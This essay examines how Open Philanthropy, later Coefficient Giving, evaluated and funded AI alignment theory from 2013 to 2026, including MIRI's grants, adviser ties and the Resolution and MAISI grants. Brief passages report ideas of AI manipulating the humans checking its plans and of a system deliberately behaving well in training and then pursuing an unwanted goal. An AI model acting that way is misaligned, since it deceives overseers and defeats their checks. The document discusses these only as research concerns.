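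Amodei and Steinhardt brought up neural networks. Amodei asked whether designers could safely put a vision system trained by Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky accepted this as long as the system only formed beliefs and didn't choose actions. He thought old-style neural networks had lost out to a newer kind that was easier to understand. Steinhardt said the newer kind was just a rebranding and that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". The contact test seems to have come from researchers who knew the technology. Karnofsky had no technical background and mostly deferred to them on such points.

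Karnofsky made an early version of the demand for experiments. He agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems eventually, but he wanted to wait for an AI that researchers could experiment on rather than rely on "our current laboratory of pure theory". Yudkowsky answered that by then there might be no time left, and that an AI able to help with such problems might not be safe to use.

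Amodei suggested an AI that explains the steps of its plans and asks people whether each step makes sense. Dewey's idea of learning from humans is closely related. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to manipulate the people checking it, and he doubted that anyone could define manipulation well enough to forbid it.

Steinhardt still favoured some theoretical work. He wanted MIRI to work on a question he had heard from Paul Christiano: if an AI had unlimited computing power but didn't know what it was supposed to value, how could it find out? This question is as idealised as anything in agent foundations, yet it excited him much more than the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-trusting programs. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had himself said in 2013 that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that its main attraction was being precise enough for other people to work on. The advisers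 who reviewed the theorem-prover paper in 2016 raised the same doubt.

### Deciders and advisers in 2016 and 2017

On the 2016 grant page, Open Philanthropy says that "we" mostly means three people. Nick Beckstead, programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Dewey, programme officer for AI risk, did much of the work of assessing the research's quality, and Karnofsky was executive director. Someone else wrote the page, and the investigators reviewed it, as did MIRI's staff before publication.

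The four advisers took part in the day-long meeting about the reviews, but the page attributes the judgements to the three staff members. It says both groups' intuitions favoured safety research close to the leading edge of machine learning. It also says some advisers thought versions of MIRI's direction could have significant value if pursued effectively, so the staff's conclusion was not simply the advisers' view.

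All four advisers had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and each had interests of his own:

- Christiano had started out on MIRI's kind of mathematics and moved towards training AI systems with human judgement.
- Steinhardt was interested in statistical methods that stay reliable when conditions change.
- Amodei had moved from biophysics to machine learning, and by 2017 he and Christiano both worked at OpenAI.
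- Chris Olah studied what goes on inside neural networks.

None of them was working mainly on agent foundations. Dewey's essay was more clearly one person's work. Other staff, the advisers and MIRI all commented on a draft, and some of their comments contradicted each other. Dewey published it without heavy revision so that people outside this small group could correct him. A separate committee later set the size of the 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI.

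### The two calls for proposals

Asya Bergal and Beckstead wrote the 2021 call. The sequence abergal posted lists a third author for three of its four research directions: Steinhardt for measuring risks, Ajeya Cotra for human feedback, and the AI researcher Owain Evans for truthful AI. It lists only Bergal and Beckstead for interpretability.

Their warning that they might not be speaking for the whole organisation covered only the section on risks. But Open Philanthropy promised to examine critically each applicant's account of how the project would help avoid the failures described there or otherwise reduce the danger. It therefore chose whom to fund partly on the basis of a view that two staff members held and their colleagues may not have shared.

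Yudkowsky would have recognized one of those failures, "competent misgeneralization", in which a system behaves well in training and then, in new circumstances, skilfully pursues a goal nobody wanted. The AI that makes people smile is an example. Steinhardt had called that class of failure implausible in 2013, and in 2021 he co-wrote the research direction that invited people to measure it. The call cites a paper by Evan Hubinger of MIRI and colleagues for a related failure, in which the AI deliberately behaves well in training. The theorists influenced which problems the funder worried about more than which methods it paid for.

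By then a few people were making most of the technical grants. In *New roles on my team*, the head of the technical safety team at the time estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in the previous year. The head alone had recommended a similar amount in part of the next year. The same post lists Muehlhauser, once MIRI's executive director, as leader of Open Philanthropy's AI governance work.

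Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) credits "our technical advisors" with helping to choose the 21 research areas, but it names neither them nor its own authors. Applicants therefore could not tell from the call whose work to look up to guess which views the advisers favoured, as applicants in 2016 could. The call does acknowledge a bias towards areas its grant evaluators knew.

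| Document | Wrote it | Advised | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 grant page | Not named | Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei, Olah | Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky |
| 2017 essay | Dewey | Staff, advisers and MIRI commented | No grant at stake |
| 2021 call | Bergal and Beckstead, with Steinhardt, Cotra and Evans | Not named | Not named |
| 2025 call | Not named | "Technical advisors", not named | Not named |

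In 2026 Emily Oehlsen and George Rosenfeld lead the division of Coefficient Giving that includes technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's advertisement for a chief of staff for the technical AI safety team describes the job as working closely with Peter Favaloro, which suggests that he runs the team. *Coefficient Giving*, a staff listing from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, names Jake Mendel as a programme officer who makes technical grants. Mendel was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The documents of 2016, 2017 and 2021 name none of these four people.

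### Did the judges favour their own approach?

Wei Dai, whom Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, made this charge in the comments under Dewey's essay. He pointed out that every adviser either had a background in machine learning or argued for an approach to alignment that relied on it, and he worried that they shared a blind spot. Open Philanthropy had also just funded OpenAI. Dai found no sign that it had consulted anyone similarly inclined to criticise OpenAI, and two of the advisers worked there.

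The best evidence for the charge concerns Christiano. Dewey's preferred alternative to MIRI's research drew heavily on Christiano's writing. A 2016 reviewer cited one of Christiano's essays as a reason for doubt. Open Philanthropy withheld the reviewers' names, so readers can't tell how close that reviewer was to Christiano. Christiano later founded ARC, which Open Philanthropy supported, and one of the starred areas in the 2025 call grew out of ARC's work.

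Christiano, who had helped to judge MIRI's papers, was also MIRI's rival. He gave his own approach roughly an even chance of working, and said MIRI's view was that it would "obviously not" work. A MIRI employee said this was about right. In the comments on Dewey's essay, Christiano argued that MIRI's programme would run into many of the same difficulties as his. Logical induction, for example, could be unreliable in much the same way as a trained network. He thought MIRI had therefore chosen the wrong problems, and that the shared difficulties should come before self-reference or logical uncertainty.

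But Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei already had most of their objections to MIRI by October 2013, when Christiano was still working on MIRI's mathematics. He was developing a theory of probability and logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop, and had just lectured on it at Harvard. These dates don't fit the idea that the doubts about MIRI began with Christiano's alternative.

Christiano was also the adviser most favourable to MIRI in 2016, which is hard to explain if he was protecting a rival programme. Open Philanthropy tried to keep his joint work with MIRI out of the review, but he and Dewey were still the only reviewers of logical induction, and both had worked with MIRI before. Any bias from those ties would probably have helped MIRI.

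Open Philanthropy handled personal ties, a separate problem, by disclosing them. It reported on its page for the 2017 OpenAI grant that Christiano and Amodei lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Its 2016 page on MIRI mentions Christiano's earlier collaboration but no personal ties. Disclosure lets outsiders discount a judgement, but doesn't give them a second one from someone without the ties.

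Finding such a person would have been difficult. Someone, apparently Steinhardt, replied to Dai that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, but conceded that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. Dai answered with a list of contributors to an online forum on agent foundations. Two of them, Abram Demski and Kosoy, had written or co-written results under review and could hardly have judged those, but others, such as Stuart Armstrong, had no such conflict. Most people on that forum had presumably decided that the subject was worth their time, which would have given them the opposite bias. Including one or two of them would still have helped the staff see whether judges' opinions of MIRI simply reflected their own fields.

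Dewey's figures put a rough limit on how much Christiano's alternative mattered. Dewey halved his estimate, from 20% to 10%, to account for other research, so ignoring learning from humans altogether could at most have doubled the final figure. The 20% already included the advisers' doubts about whether the theory would apply.

The more serious problem is that the review relied on some of the same people as before. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had compared notes on MIRI for years, so their agreement in 2016 partly repeated their agreement in 2013. Christiano and Olah had not been at the earlier meeting, so their opinions were the newer evidence. The page reports the consensus but not each adviser's opinion, so outsiders cannot separate the newer evidence from the earlier agreement.

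## How consistently the tests were applied

A funder applies its tests consistently if it treats similar cases the same way or gives a reason for treating them differently. For example, it can fairly give different amounts to two theories that seem equally unlikely to apply to trained networks if only one has other donors.

Outsiders can only partly check how consistently Open Philanthropy applied its tests, because it published the grants it made but not the applications it refused. If it turned down ten theorists for a fault that it overlooked in an eleventh, the public would see only the eleventh. The type of grant also matters. General support covers everything an organisation does, so a funder can give it while doubting the organisation's theory. A grant for a particular project is better evidence of how the funder judged the research.

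The table compares the published reasons for ten decisions. It covers the grants to MIRI and ARC, the awards under the 2021 call, and a grant to a group at the University of Texas at Austin. It also covers two grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2026, one to Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, and one to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI).

| Recipient | Sum | Applicability | Contact with networks | Expert opinion | Other reasons |
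|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | Against | Against | Mostly against | Neglect, diversity, past work, thanks |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75M | – | – | One reviewer for, advisers on balance against | Less worry about over-endorsing |
| MIRI, 2019 | $2.65M | – | – | – | Committee's votes |
| MIRI, 2020 | $7.70M | – | – | – | Committee's votes |
| ARC, March 2022 | $265,000 | For, as an aim | – | – | – |
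| 2021 call, awards from April 2022 | $15.7M | – | For | – | – |
| ARC, November 2022 | $1.25M | For, as an aim | – | – | – |
| Texas, 2025 | $1.65M | – | – | – | – |
| Resolution, 2026 | $160M | – | – | – | High conviction |
| MAISI, 2026 | $10M | – | – | – | Draws in mathematicians |

A dash means the funder did not mention the test in its reasons. The table omits columns for guarantees and for checks by experiment because the funder mentioned neither for any of the ten.

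### Why MIRI got its first $500,000

In 2016 MIRI did badly on the tests Open Philanthropy reported, but still received $500,000. Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could have argued for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the figure they thought would best signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. The sum was similar to what they expected to give academics towards the higher end of the field, though they warned that this didn't mean they valued MIRI's research alone that highly.

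Most of their reasons for giving anything did not depend on the papers they had reviewed:

- Their assessment might be wrong, and if it was, few traditional funders would step in.
- MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, which might make it good at finding their flaws.
- It had written about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001. The advisers and the staff generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition of this.
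- It had given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC.
- It could put new money to use quickly.
- Its senior staff had put several times as much work into the review as charities usually did for one of GiveWell's "participation grants", and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time.

Some of the reservations also had little to do with theory. The staff believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

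A reward for early warnings is compatible with any view of logical uncertainty, so the grant did not contradict the staff's tests. But the grant does not show how much they would have paid for the theory alone.

Dewey came closer to answering that in 2017. He weighed his 10% credence that the theory would be very helpful alongside three practical considerations. He expected the funder's technical grants to do most of their good by increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and agent foundations was worse at this than other research. But other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas most technical safety research also needed a lot of the funder's staff time.

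The last two considerations can outweigh a poor result on relevance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 million would raise a neglected theory's output by 50% but a popular approach's output by only 5%, because the popular approach is short of people. If the theory has a 10% chance of being very helpful and the popular approach has a 40% chance, the expected gain is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the theory and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 for the popular approach.

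Dewey concluded that someone should fund enough of this work to keep gathering evidence on whether it would apply, and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for that and was ambivalent about funding it to do more, so his reasoning supports a steady grant better than a growing one.

### What renewal was supposed to require

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, it saw a strong chance of renewing it a year later, because most of its open questions would take longer to settle. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need at least one of three things:

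- a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" that agent foundations was relevant
- impressive results from MIRI's newer agenda on machine learning
- new positive impact of some other kind

Elsewhere on the same page, the staff set a stricter condition. They were unlikely to keep renewing their support two or three years later unless they saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. If MIRI had spent those years running an excellent training programme but had proved nothing of interest, it would have met the first condition but not this one.

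Open Philanthropy first renewed its support for MIRI in October 2017, before the reassessment was due. It gave $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One reason was the very positive review of logical induction. The other was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a larger grant would no longer look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

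The second reason concerns Open Philanthropy's other grants rather than MIRI. The review strengthened the case that the research was valuable, but it did not make that case easier for outsiders to evaluate, because Open Philanthropy published neither the review nor the reviewer's name. Open Philanthropy also committed money for three years, well past the planned reassessment.

In February 2019 MIRI received another grant, which overlapped with the 2017 one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the total was $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Spread evenly over their terms, the 2017 and 2019 grants together came to about $2.6 million a year. In 2016 the staff had declined to give $1.5 million a year, mainly because of doubts about agent foundations.

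Open Philanthropy explained the 2019 grant by writing that it saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in its earlier write-ups. This is weak evidence that it re-examined the research, since it used the same wording for grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community organisation that doesn't do alignment theory. Open Philanthropy published no reassessment of the kind it had planned.

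The 2020 grant was by far the largest, at $7,703,750, and Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for it. MIRI calculated that this grant and the unpaid half of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. This implies budgets of about $7.3 million a year, compared with $2 million in 2016. Soares had told the staff in 2016 that he would not spend additional time on fundraising if he had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves.

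By 2020 MIRI had done work that might have met the conditions, such as a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger of MIRI and colleagues on trained networks that develop their own objectives. Open Philanthropy didn't mention this paper or anything else MIRI had produced since 2017. The staff may have felt that the 2017 review had already provided the stronger case they wanted, in which case even the strict condition was met. But they never wrote this, and outsiders couldn't judge MIRI's new research because much of it was private.

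Other funders still gave MIRI much less. MIRI announced two more grants at the same time: $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (half of what MIRI had expected) and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. This supports Open Philanthropy's original point about neglect, but it doesn't explain why the neglect justified so much more money than before.

The four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a separate project to retrain people for work on AI safety.

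### The committee

The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants, which make up 71% of the $14.6 million. Its members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, they read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and then voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the amount of each grant.

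Averaging votes, unlike taking a majority, lets one enthusiast fund a theory generously despite the other members' doubts. Suppose five members are dividing $20 million. Four would each give MIRI $1 million, and the fifth would give it $16 million. The average is $4 million, while the middle vote is $1 million. If one of the four sceptics decides that the theory is irrelevant and votes for nothing, the grant falls by only $200,000, so no member can block a theory for failing a test.

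Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. It called its general approach "hits-based", meaning that it was willing to back projects that would probably fail, as long as success would be important enough. Averaging suits that approach, and it suits a theory with a small chance of mattering a great deal.

The committee also compared MIRI with a different set of alternatives. In 2016 the staff had compared agent foundations with other research on AI risk, but the committee was dividing money among large grantees in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Knowing whether a theory describes trained networks doesn't help to choose between MIRI and a community organisation.

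Open Philanthropy published the procedure but not the members' names, their votes, the size of the budget or their reasons for individual grants. Its staff said they had found it hard to decide how large each grant should be, and felt they were vetting these organisations less than they would have liked. They also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply the staff had investigated. Donors would have made that mistake if they took the growth in MIRI's grants as a sign that its theory had passed a closer inspection.

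The committee ended in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams took over its work.

### Theorists under the 2021 call

Open Philanthropy was much stricter about contact with trained networks in its 2021 call. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally listed 24 recipients and awards totaling $14,459,002. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy updated the total to $15,700,072 and the list to 23 recipients, adding three academics and removing four people it had listed without an institution. Open Philanthropy did not claim that either list was complete.

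Two of the recipients are known for theory. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, introduced PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on a learner's error based on how far training moves it from a starting distribution over possible solutions. These bounds can therefore avoid VC theory's problem of counting everything a network could represent. Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, uses methods from statistical physics to analyse neural networks.

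Open Philanthropy listed McAllester under measuring and forecasting risks and Ganguli under interpretability. It didn't describe their projects, so the awards show that it was willing to fund theorists, but not that it funded them to prove theorems. It also listed Chelsea Finn of Stanford under "Other", so it seems to have been more flexible about its four research directions than about deep learning.

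This call, which offered at most $1 million per project, had no obvious place for an applicant who wanted to continue MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. Yet Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $7.7 million the year before. A funder can reasonably run a narrow programme alongside broad support for an organisation, but then how strictly it judges theorists depends on which programme they apply to. Open Philanthropy could have explained the difference by citing its other reasons for supporting MIRI, but it didn't do so in the call or on the 2020 grant page.

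### ARC and the Texas group

ARC received two grants, both in 2022. Open Philanthropy lists the first as $265,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which reproduces the funder's records, dates it to March. The second was $1.25 million over two years, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) dates it to November. Open Philanthropy described ARC as focusing on techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems and that would scale to future ones.

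This is applicability, and it distinguishes ARC from MIRI, whose problems didn't assume any particular kind of AI. But Open Philanthropy was describing an aim, and ARC hadn't yet found such a technique. ARC also ran an evaluations project that later became the independent organisation METR, so Open Philanthropy's general support may have paid for more than theory.

Open Philanthropy published no outside reviews of ARC's research, apparently because it had stopped explaining most grants in detail, whether or not they were for theory. Redwood Research, which does mostly experimental work, received $10.7 million in 2022, and the published description of its work was a single sentence. The lack of reviews does not seem to have been favouritism towards a theorist who had been one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, although it could look that way next to the 2016 investigation of MIRI. ARC also received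 only $1.5 million in all, about a tenth of what MIRI had received.

The Texas grant came later, in a year when Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for theory. Good Ventures confirms that the grant was $1,650,000 over three years for research led by Scott Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates it to May 2025. The published description contains no reasons for the grant beyond its topic and doesn't connect it with that year's call for proposals.

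*Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* describes the plans of Aaronson's group to study interpretability, backdoors hidden by cryptography, and how networks behave on data unlike their training data. The group would also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. These topics are close to several areas of the 2025 call, so the grant looks consistent with it. It is harder to tell whether the theorems will rest on realistic assumptions, because the group had yet to do the work.

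Some of Aaronson's readers doubted that theorists could contribute much. One argued that people would be sceptical of alignment theory as long as the theory of deep learning was so undeveloped. Aaronson accepted that theory would play a smaller role than experiment, but he gave an argument he had heard from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that for safety it is no longer enough to say "we tried it and it worked".

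Another reader objected that Aaronson had only named areas where proofs might help, and still had to show why they would help more than engineering. The reader worried that computer scientists were shaping their research to look important next to the successes of practitioners. Aaronson replied that the foundations of modern cryptography came from theory, and that theory was at least worth trying here. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, so his main alternatives were moral philosophy and political advocacy.

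That is a good reason for Aaronson to do theory, but a funder could pay other people. The precedent is the stronger part of his reply, but cryptographers choose the systems they prove things about. Their task is therefore more like designing an AI that people understand, as MIRI hoped to do, than like explaining a network someone else has trained.

### Why the decisions differed

Much of the variation makes sense if relevance was only one input, as the staff wrote in 2016. Dewey gave similar reasons in 2017, before most of the funding increases. The other inputs explain why a theory with poor prospects got some money. They explain the increases less well, because MIRI's early record was the same in 2020 as in 2016, and a funder needs to reward past work only once.

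Changing beliefs about deep learning explain a different part of the record, the 2021 call and the 2025 criteria. As trained networks became more capable, someone who accepted the advisers' view should have favored theory about networks more and agent foundations less. Changing beliefs don't explain MIRI's grants, which grew from $500,000 a year to more than $4 million while deep learning was advancing quickly.

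The change in decision-makers fits the timing better. A different group, using a different rule, made the two committee grants, and a third group wrote the 2021 call. But the committee can't explain the whole increase, because the annual sum had already gone up two and a half times in 2017.

Familiarity probably helped too. In 2016 the staff counted MIRI's closeness to their own values in its favour, and they later described the committee as "a small set of close-in people". Knowing a group for years can give a funder better evidence about its judgement, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but it could still put an equally good stranger at a disadvantage. Most recipients under the 2021 call were university academics, many with no obvious ties to the funder, but they had to work with deep learning systems. A fair test would compare them with unknown theorists whom Open Philanthropy refused,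 but it has not published those cases.

A larger budget also makes grants larger, even if the tests stay the same. The staff's remark about signalling suggests this, since the same sum looked like less of an endorsement once they were making more grants.

### Larger grants for theory in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder's $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest ever for AI safety, was nearly as large as its 2024 total for all this work and about 11 times the four MIRI grants combined.

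Coefficient Giving had also become much faster at approving grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and investigations are shorter. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for MAISI 12 days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal that July. Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for a $500,000 grant.

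Coefficient Giving said it moved quickly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and new donors might soon enter the field, and it wanted organisations to be ready for their money. Moving quickly is riskier when research is hard to judge. Coefficient Giving limited that risk somewhat with Resolution by making $52 million of the grant depend on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The other $108 million is unconditional. Neither condition depends on whether a theorem describes a trained network.

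Resolution combines theory with experiments. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to study how networks learn. They hope to prove that certain ways of training an AI make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. They will make assumptions about the training process, since they don't expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, and then run experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

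A reviewer applying the 2016 objections would ask how much training is enough, since a long-run guarantee may take hold too late to matter. The theory would be a borderline case under the 2025 rule on realistic assumptions. Its assumptions may fail for real networks, but Resolution plans to test the theory and to change the networks where it can. Resolution also accepts that its theories will be "toy", so even a formal proof will need experimental support. Its work therefore has more contact with trained networks than agent foundations had, which is a reasonable ground for treating it differently.

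Resolution differs less from MIRI in its lack of a track record. Resolution writes that no theory-focused alignment nonprofit has yet affected how developers do deep learning at the largest scale. Dewey had counted a similar gap against MIRI. Resolution treats it as a reason to build something bigger, arguing that AI can now speed up mathematics and experiments. The recent proofs by AI make the claim about mathematics plausible, but faster proofs won't make a theory relevant to deep learning if it starts from the wrong definitions. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

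Coefficient Giving said it funded MAISI to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hemmadi (2026) reports that the institute aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, which removes an outside check that a funder might have relied on. Tsimerman was new to the field, so long familiarity with the funder is unlikely to explain his quick grant. His reputation in mathematics may have played a similar role, but a Fields Medal doesn't show that a mathematician's work is relevant to deep learning, only that the mathematician is able.

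Coefficient Giving has published no new criteria for theory since its 2025 guide, which it still hosts with a note that some of its older content may be outdated. It may publish more, since MATS advertises placements in which junior grantmakers might help write part of a future call. So the written tests haven't changed, but the funder is now willing to pay far more for theory before anyone can show that it passes them.

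The clearest test of consistency is agent foundations itself, because Resolution has started a team to continue it. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as colleagues. They plan to work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, "in the spirit of" MIRI's old team. Gillen argues that AI lacks the means most engineers have to reason precisely about situations nobody has seen. He also defends curiosity as a motive, because researchers who lose it can easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. This directly challenges a funder that wants theorists to keep checking their work against language models.

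Gillen nevertheless agrees with much of what the 2016 advisers said. He thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. Coefficient Giving considers short timelines plausible enough to reorganise its grantmaking around them, though it also funds work suited to longer ones. Agent foundations could sensibly be part of that work, especially if AI speeds up the research.

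Coefficient Giving has not published that argument. It may not have chosen the team, since Resolution gives its research directors substantial control over what they study and whom they hire. But it was Resolution's only funder at the start, so its money is probably paying for agent foundations again. Demski and Garrabrant wrote "Inductive Coherence" with two others, and Coefficient Giving's adviser in 2016 could not connect that paper to safety.
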